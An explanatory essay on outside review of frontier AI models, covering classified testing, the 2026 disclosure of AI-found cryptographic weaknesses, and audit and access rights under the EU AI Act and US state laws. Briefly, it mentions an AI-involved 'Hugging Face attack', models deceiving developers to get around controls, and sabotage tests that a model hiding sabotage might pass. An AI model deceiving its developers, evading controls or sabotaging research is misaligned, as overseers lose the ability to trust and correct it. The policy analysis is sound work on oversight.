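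Using two unrelated models on the same transcripts is safer than relying on one. If each misses 30 percent of the incidents and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figure would be between 9 and 30 percent. The reviewer can measure it by planting known incidents in the transcripts, and can describe the work as safety research in some batches and as routine sorting in others. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that both models passed as harmless. This work is slow and often boring for someone earning $450,000 a year, but no developer's model can influence the result.

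## Reviewing classified work

A reviewer testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon has to know enough about weapon design to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Governments keep that knowledge secret, and most developers don't have it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that outside testing may be particularly helpful in classified areas for this reason. A government reviewer then knows something the developer doesn't, which reverses their usual positions, but almost nobody else can check what either of them says.

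### Clearances, need-to-know and accredited rooms

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. The main American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the Energy Department has its own "Q" clearance for nuclear weapons data. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. In late 2024, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. A reviewer who applied when METR published its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would probably still have been waiting in mid-November, by which time OpenAI had announced its cyber rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

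To read a classified file, a person must have both a clearance and a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires the information. The office that holds the file normally decides whether it does.

People can read the most sensitive material only in a room or building that security officials have accredited. The facility is built to resist eavesdropping, its computers have no internet connection, and visitors leave their phones outside. To test a large model there, testers must bring in the weights, the testing software and enough powerful chips, and get the equipment approved. If something breaks, they can't download a fix or send the error message to someone outside.

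Security clearance rules exclude many people who understand AI. The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 37 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. Some of the others have since become citizens, but many haven't. Britain usually expects applicants to have lived there for several years. In its job advertisements, the UK AISI has stated a strong preference for people who are eligible for one of the lower levels of vetting, and warned that some posts may require a higher level.

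Suppose 200 outsiders could competently review a piece of work. Half are citizens, half of those will accept the restrictions, and 90 percent of those get a clearance, which leaves 45. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, a review by all 45 would find it 99 percent of the time. If the office in charge decides that only five need to know, the review will find it about 41 percent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show why need-to-know restrictions can damage a review more than the clearance process does.

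Cleared reviewers also accept limits, often lifelong, on what they can say, and may have to submit their writing to the government before publishing it. Anthropic could have lifted its commercial redactions to METR's report at any time, but a reviewer who reveals classified information without authorization may go to prison.

### A safety board with a legal right to look

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at the sites where the Energy Department builds and maintains American nuclear warheads. The Board can make recommendations that the Energy Secretary has to answer, but it can't close a plant. Its staff hold clearances, and the law gave it ready access to whatever facilities, people and information it considered necessary.

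In May 2018, the department issued Order 140.1, which interpreted that right much more narrowly. The order allowed officials to withhold drafts and internal deliberations, and it excluded many lower-hazard facilities from the Board's oversight. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, officials kept Board staff out of the deliberations in some reviews of explosive safety. The staff could still read the final reports, but they couldn't hear what the experts disagreed about.

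The Board objected that the law let it, not the department, decide what it needed. Congress largely agreed, and in December 2019 it passed a law that entitled the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" and allowed the department to refuse only people who lacked a clearance or didn't need the information for their duties. GAO reported in October 2020 that the two sides still disagreed about access. They didn't sign a written agreement until 2022, almost four years after the order.

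The Board did better than a reviewer with only a contract would have, because it could cite a law and ask Congress to strengthen it. But its case also shows that an agency can narrow a legal right without repealing it. Any classified program needs a need-to-know exception, so the exception is hard to remove, and it still gives officials some room to refuse. Access to drafts matters for AI reviewers too, because a developer's final risk report may sound confident about a point that its staff argued over for weeks.

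### JASON and its sponsors

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, that has done technical studies for the government since 1960. Members spend part of their summers on this work, and many have security clearances. The group chooses its own members, and they have jobs elsewhere, so they can give unwelcome advice without much risk to their careers.

Their sponsors can still end the arrangement. In 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted JASON to accept three new members. JASON refused, and DARPA stopped sponsoring it. Another Pentagon office then took over. In 2019, the Pentagon decided not to renew the contract through which JASON worked. It said it now needed one study instead of several, and that keeping the larger contract no longer made economic sense. Other agencies ordered studies through the same contract, so they stood to lose JASON's advice too.

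The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, stepped in within weeks and gave the group a contract until January 2020. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep using the group.

Cleared scientists can't replace a lost client as easily as an ordinary consulting firm can, because a government body has to sponsor their clearances and agree that they need to know the information. A panel like JASON for AI would be safer with two or more sponsors and funding fixed for several years. But agencies could still avoid asking it awkward questions, and JASON mostly studies what its sponsors ask it to.

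### Laboratories that check each other

Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design American nuclear weapons, act as outside reviewers of each other's work. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs, and the government founded Livermore in 1952, partly to create competition. Each laboratory has its own designers and computer models. Its reviewers already have the clearances and know the subject as well as the people they review, and professional pride gives them a reason to find mistakes.

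The laboratories' directors report every year on the condition of the warheads, and the law requires each director to have a "red team" of experts challenge the assessment. The Energy and Defense Secretaries can add comments when they send the reports to the president, but they can't change the reports.

*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*, a 2015 report on this system by a National Academies committee, found peer review of the nuclear parts of warheads generally healthy. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts, had no equivalent rival, so it had to rely more on separate internal teams and outside experts. The committee was more worried about design competition, which had become rare since the Cold War. It recommended that rival teams design, build and test prototypes, without nuclear explosions, to keep their skills.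 People who only review old designs may eventually lose the knowledge they need to review well.

The two laboratories aren't fully independent. Both work for the NNSA, and they share much of the data from nuclear tests that ended in 1992, so both could make the same mistake.

Los Alamos and Livermore can show each other nearly everything because the government owns the secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a small version of this in summer 2025, when they tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. They were probably better prepared than almost any outsider, but neither gave the other its most capable unreleased model. Companies competing for customers can't be as open as the two laboratories, though each could send a few specialists to a government facility to examine one narrow claim.

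### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

In April 2024, the NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they would reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. American law treats most facts about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces them, even if that person never saw a government file. A model's answer could therefore contain classified information that Anthropic's staff weren't allowed to read.

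Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The NNSA couldn't share the secret facts that made some answers dangerous, and Anthropic withheld its users' conversations to protect their privacy. So the NNSA turned what it had learned into a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic used the list to write and test artificial conversations.

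Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. On a set of more than 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught about 95 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. If half the prompts were harmless, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2 percent. The classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations, including some about news from the Middle East, so Anthropic had to add a check that considered more context.

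This was a sensible way for two parties to cooperate without sharing their secrets. Its weakness is that only the NNSA can judge whether the list leaves out something important. Anthropic can measure only how well the classifier follows the list.

Even telling a developer which answers were correct can reveal too much. If testers grade each answer right or wrong, 20 grades are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. Reporting only an overall result, like a pass-or-fail enclave test, gives the developer little help in fixing the problem.

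### Classified testing in 2026

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments and let specialists from other agencies take part. The UK AISI, as part of the British government, can also draw on national security experts. It publishes much about its cyber ranges but keeps the details of many chemical and biological tests private. A developer may learn from such tests that its model is dangerous without learning exactly why. The testers usually can't see enough of the training data to tell where a dangerous fact came from.

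The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, may be doing more than either institute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models.

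The report names neither the models nor any sources for these claims, so outsiders can't judge how strict the testing is. If the report is accurate, the government has power that private reviewers lack. But if the NSA holds back a model for a good reason, the developer may be unable to say so. Other developers then can't learn from the problem, and the public can't tell whether the agency applies the same standard to everyone.

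### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

Much of this became an urgent practical problem in December 2026. Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number. Newer "post-quantum" systems use different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers.

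On December 2, the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use. The next day, The New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and limit future work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

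The two companies responded in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that they had promptly told the government, that the weaknesses didn't affect the American post-quantum standards, and that the public was in no immediate danger. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

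The statement didn't mention a request to pause, but VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause and that it's unclear whether all of them complied. He adds that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Accounts of what the NSA wanted next also differ. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency was considering restrictions. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian, also citing Reuters, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the NSA has already imposed a shutdown on the companies and is proposing rules for later research. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing the reports of a requested pause. The public can't settle even this fairly simple factual dispute, because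 the people who know the answer aren't publishing the request, if there was one.

### Who has been able to check

Groups outside the companies, including American officials, British officials and some other technology companies, have learned something about the weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid". He said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. His confirmation is some evidence for the finding, because Britain has its own codebreakers, but he didn't say how anyone had checked it.

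Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, also received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince: "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common system, was affected. That advice is useful for deciding what to replace, but it doesn't help an outside cryptographer judge whether the danger is two years away or ten.

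Anthropic handled a separate discovery very differently. This was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which underlie several of the post-quantum standards. On November 16, Anthropic shared the mathematics with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose website lists 21 cryptographers from universities and companies. Two weeks later, Anthropic published the work and the group published its verdict.

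CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters mainly in theory. The attack shows that security would grow more slowly than expected if designers enlarged the systems in a particular way, but it needs far more computation than older attacks against the standards people use. CIRG used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few. The group expected the attack to improve, and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems while developing alternatives with different mathematical foundations.

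Within two weeks, a few outsiders turned an alarming result into advice that others could use and check. The group also asked developers to share which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks show which systems people can switch to with more confidence. The companies presumably have failed attacks alongside their restricted findings, and could perhaps share those more safely than the successful ones.

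### The argument against slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award in 2012, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that modern cryptography is strong largely because independent experts have spent decades attacking it in the open. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.

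Two cases from cryptography support the claim that others will eventually rediscover a secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals agency, found the essentials of RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977. IBM knew by 1974 about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Academic researchers published it in 1990. These secrets lasted about 4 and 16 years, but nobody could run thousands of AI mathematicians at once then, so the next gap might be much shorter.

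But a delay of even a year or two could be valuable if defenders use it to replace vulnerable systems. The NSA could also reasonably worry about theft, and stopping the research would leave less to steal. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

This is a good reason to keep a working attack secret for a while and guard it closely, but a weaker reason to stop looking for attacks. A company that doesn't know what its model can do may release it and leave customers to discover its capabilities. Companies make roughly this argument when they defend their tests. A pause by two or three American companies also wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere.

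The reported limit to a small team would make independent review particularly difficult. As in the example of the five reviewers, a small group is more likely to miss a flaw in the attack, or an easy improvement that makes it practical. The group would also coordinate with the NSA, which benefits when foreign governments use weak encryption. The NSA shouldn't be the only judge of when everyone else learns the details, even though it might handle the findings well and publicly urged people to upgrade in this case. Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government instead, and that outside cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk.

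The reviewers who work inside Anthropic may not have access to the findings either. METR has roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment team, but a team limited at the NSA's request might exclude most of the risk staff too. The public record doesn't show whether METR's reviewers knew about the weaknesses. If they didn't, they assessed the company without knowing about one of its models' most important abilities.

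### Partial remedies

Reviewers can write a public report alongside a classified one, as the Pentagon's test office and JASON have both done. But readers of the public version can't see whether it is a fair summary. In 2009, JASON's public summary of a classified study was reassuring about extending the lives of existing warheads. Laboratory directors later told a congressman that the summary understated the challenges, and the public couldn't tell who was right. As with commercial redactions, reviewers could at least state which way the hidden evidence points. They could also state whether any member of the team disagreed.

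A panel with clearances could also report to legislators. Members of Congress don't need ordinary clearances to see classified material, but few of them could check a proof in number theory, and most of their cleared staff aren't mathematicians. A panel of cryptographers could check the proofs for the intelligence committees, which could then question the NSA about its reasons for secrecy. The panel should be able to go to the committees without the NSA's permission, or it would have the same weakness as JASON in 2019. Britain's parliamentary intelligence committee has a useful practice of marking deletions in its public reports with asterisks, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

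Someone should also check whether the information needs to be secret. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. It also encourages people with authorized access, including cleared reviewers, to challenge classifications they believe are wrong. An appeals panel of officials from several agencies has released all or part of most of the documents it has ruled on, which suggests that agencies often keep too much secret. But appeals can take years, so they would be little help to someone deciding this month which encryption to replace.

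The order also covers only information that the government owns, controls or had someone produce for it, so a weakness that a company finds by itself is not automatically classified, unlike a nuclear weapon design. Unless the companies have agreed otherwise, they can probably show the work to a few outside cryptographers under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, as Anthropic did with its lattice results. They could also set a publication date now, perhaps soon after critical systems move to the new standards, and require a new decision for any delay.

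Cryptographers can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing it, an option most reviewers lack. If the weakness affects RSA, outsiders could publish a number much larger than anyone has openly factored and ask the companies for its prime factors. A correct answer would be easy to check and would show that the attack is real while revealing little about the method. A failure to answer would be harder to interpret, since the companies might be unwilling to use the computing power. The test also couldn't show that there is no immediate threat, because an attack that needs a lot of computing power today may need much less once someone finds a better version.

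## What the law lets reviewers demand

AI companies could ignore a factoring challenge, as they can refuse most requests from outside reviewers. A reviewer who depends on the developer's permission has to consider whether an awkward request might keep them from being invited back. A legal right removes most of that pressure, because a developer can't choose to exclude a regulator.

A legal right to demand records is of limited use to a reviewer who doesn't know what to ask for. The FAA's engineers, for example, could have asked Boeing about MCAS but saw no reason to. A good access law therefore needs to give reviewers a way to reach records they have never heard of, and the regulator needs staff who can understand those records.

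The table shows the main arrangements in Europe and the United States, along with British testing, as of December 2026. Only the EU's AI Act already gives outsiders a legal right to examine a model.

| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer can demand | After a refusal or a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Apparently the Commission | Documents, information and access to the model | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
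| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No required reviewer | Nobody | Nothing beyond what developers must publish or report | Penalties for missing or false disclosures |
| White House Accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | No legal penalty under the accord |
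| US and UK testing agreements | Government | Government pays its own testers | Whatever the developer agrees to | No penalty for refusing; a deliberate lie to US officials could be a crime |

### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers it receives are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act. The office can also investigate Europe-wide risks from the most advanced models, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel.

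Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code, and hosting infrastructure, and for permission to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company must ensure that technical limits don't materially impede the evaluation. This is much more than the "appropriate" access for outside testers in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

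Each request has to specify the components the Commission wants, which is difficult if it doesn't know a component exists. The Commission could partly solve this by asking for whatever the company's own risk staff can use. But the regulation describes access to the model, so the Commission would probably have to request internal messages separately, as documents.

The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do. This protects private test questions, but testers working on the company's servers would have to trust that the logs were off unless they had a technical check, such as a secure enclave.

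The Commission can do the work itself or appoint independent experts from an open call or the scientific panel. The rules refer to EU procurement law, which suggests that the Commission pays these experts. Before appointing an expert, it has to consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore count against it without automatically ruling it out. The rule is sensible but may exclude some of the people who know the companies best. A company can object that an expert isn't qualified or independent, but it can't veto the choice, whereas OpenAI can veto members of Transluce's team.

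The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out the maximum fines, which at 3 percent would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds include withholding access to the model and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or negligently. Negligence matters because some of the worst gaps in reviews have been accidental. If Anthropic had given the Commission its first search of cybersecurity transcripts, which missed a set containing a serious incident, good faith would not have been enough. The company would have had to show that it had searched carefully.

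In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must have initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health. A company racing to release a model might fear such an order more than a fine.

The Commission's enforcement powers over the most advanced models have applied only since August 2, 2026 (European Commission), so it is too early to judge them by results. The company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce a request for access, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing.

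The Act's largest gap may be its coverage of internal models. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is much less clear whether the Commission has the right to examine a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it in July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to a memo by the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

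The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, requires an annual independent audit of any developer that meets two conditions:

- it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year

The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Revenue is easy to check, but the computing power used in training is a rough guide to danger, because a developer that finds more efficient training methods could build an equally capable model below the threshold.

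The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. That right doesn't expressly include access to the model's weights or permission to run tests. The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the safety framework it wrote for itself. An auditor could confirm that staff ran a promised sabotage test without checking whether the test would catch a model that was good at hiding sabotage.

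The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions for trade secrets, but the Act doesn't include the EU's rule that restrictions must not materially impede the work. An auditor who has to remember hundreds of pages will probably miss contradictions between them.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act allows redactions only for certain reasons, such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and the developer must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The report must also describe what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should get at least a rough idea of what was missing. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the attorney general's copy can have the same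 redactions as the public one, which seems odd, since the attorney general has to enforce the law. The developer must keep the unredacted version while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so an investigator could presumably still subpoena it.

If the developer withholds a document, the auditor can record the refusal but can't sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary documents doesn't meet the law's requirements.

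The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it seems to cover answers to an auditor. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could skip its first audit and pay no more in penalties than the audit would have cost. If a false answer has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 for a first violation in Illinois and up to €60 million in the EU for the company with €20 billion in turnover. A scandal would probably hurt the company more than the Illinois penalty, but one could also happen without a law.

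Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor, as Gujarat did before its experiment. The Act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic if Anthropic still owned part of it. The developer also can't make payment depend on the findings. But the auditor may still want to be hired again, and the Act doesn't provide for the independent re-checks that Gujarat used.

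### Disclosure without access

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on what developers disclose. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting among the common obligations. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

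Neither California's law nor New York's gives outside reviewers access to anything unpublished. Latham & Watkins write that the Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law". California requires large developers to state how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can lawfully answer that none were involved.

Disclosure still helps a reviewer who gets access some other way. Once a developer has published a promise to monitor all internal use, the reviewer can look for unmonitored systems, and the developer can't deny making the promise.

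Reviewers will probably learn less from incident reports than they might expect. Illinois, whose law largely follows the other two, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and presumably caused far less damage than that. It might still qualify under a third category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But the deception must occur outside tests designed to elicit it and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. OpenAI could have reasonably argued that it didn't have to report the attack.

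State law also applies to models that developers use only internally. California already requires large developers' frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, and requires the developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Illinois adopted both requirements. The summaries are confidential and come from the developer, but the state at least learns from them that there is something to ask about.

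### The White House Accord and government testing

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

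President Trump's AI "constitution" creates no legal requirements for now. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The task force that follows up on it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

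In early December, the task force and the companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by January 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract that gives the auditor a few documents and two weeks. OpenAI already presents its embedded program as fulfilling the accord, so the deadline may change little there.

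Government testing in the United States is also voluntary. CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before release and build on renegotiated Biden-era agreements (The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026)). In June, Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews by August 1. They finished it on time but wouldn't say whether they would publish it (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Outsiders can't easily judge what a company has agreed to if the terms are secret.

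Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but they aren't legally binding, and the UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. The British and American governments are still harder to refuse than a nonprofit like METR, because they are also customers and potential regulators. CAISI, the American institute, has another advantage over METR, because federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government about something important within its responsibilities. A developer that chose to answer CAISI's questions would therefore have a strong reason to answer honestly.

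### Employees who talk to reviewers

The Illinois Act forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They can also report anonymously inside the company, which must update them every month.

This list of protected recipients omits the independent auditor, even though the same Act requires the audit. An employee who told the auditor that a safety test was a sham would be protected only if another law applied. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Act as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws, and California's list also omits the auditor. Neither list would clearly have protected the OpenAI researcher who says the company objected to his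 talking to outside safety organizations.

These provisions also cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might be the first to see a model misbehave but would not be covered. Illinois amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations more widely, but many conversations with reviewers are about things that break no law. An employee who mentions that nobody reads the monitoring alerts may not know whether this is a violation.

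EU whistleblower law protects people who report AI Act violations to the authorities. Talking to an expert appointed by the European Commission should be safer than talking to a private evaluator, since the expert acts on the Commission's behalf. It's less clear how much the law helps an employee in San Francisco.

American lawmakers could fix much of this by adding auditors and approved evaluators to the list of recipients, and by protecting any employee who answers their questions honestly. They could still let companies discipline someone who gives a reviewer material unrelated to safety.

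### Cost, security and too few auditors

Cost is a weak objection for companies this large. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.2 percent of its revenue. Duplication is a stronger objection, because developers have to follow what Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, but only if that law or document requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord has no binding requirements, so it would be a poor substitute.

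Developers can also reasonably worry about security, since attackers have already broken into METR's systems. The laws partly address this. Illinois law allows on-site review, and the Commission must check an expert's security before appointing them. No precaution will remove the risk, but developers already accept a similar risk whenever they give an employee or contractor access.

The objection that audits will turn into checklists is harder to answer. Illinois can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. A promise to review alerts "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, so it is safer for the developer than a promise that staff will read every serious alert within 24 hours, which is easy to audit and easy to break. The Act requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and a good auditor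 could use this requirement to point out that a vague promise achieves nothing. But an auditor who only confirms that the paperwork exists could probably satisfy the law too.

Much therefore depends on who does the audits, and few people are qualified. The accord's six signatories had about four weeks after the deadline was announced to hire an auditor, and even METR has struggled to find enough qualified staff. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could perhaps meet that test with a few contractors.

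A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. This seems right, because a developer has several reasons to prefer a cheap two-week examination to a three-month one. The time before 2028 should help Illinois, since firms can train auditors once they know customers will need them. But the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and nobody has yet settled what those are for a claim such as "this model would not sabotage our research".
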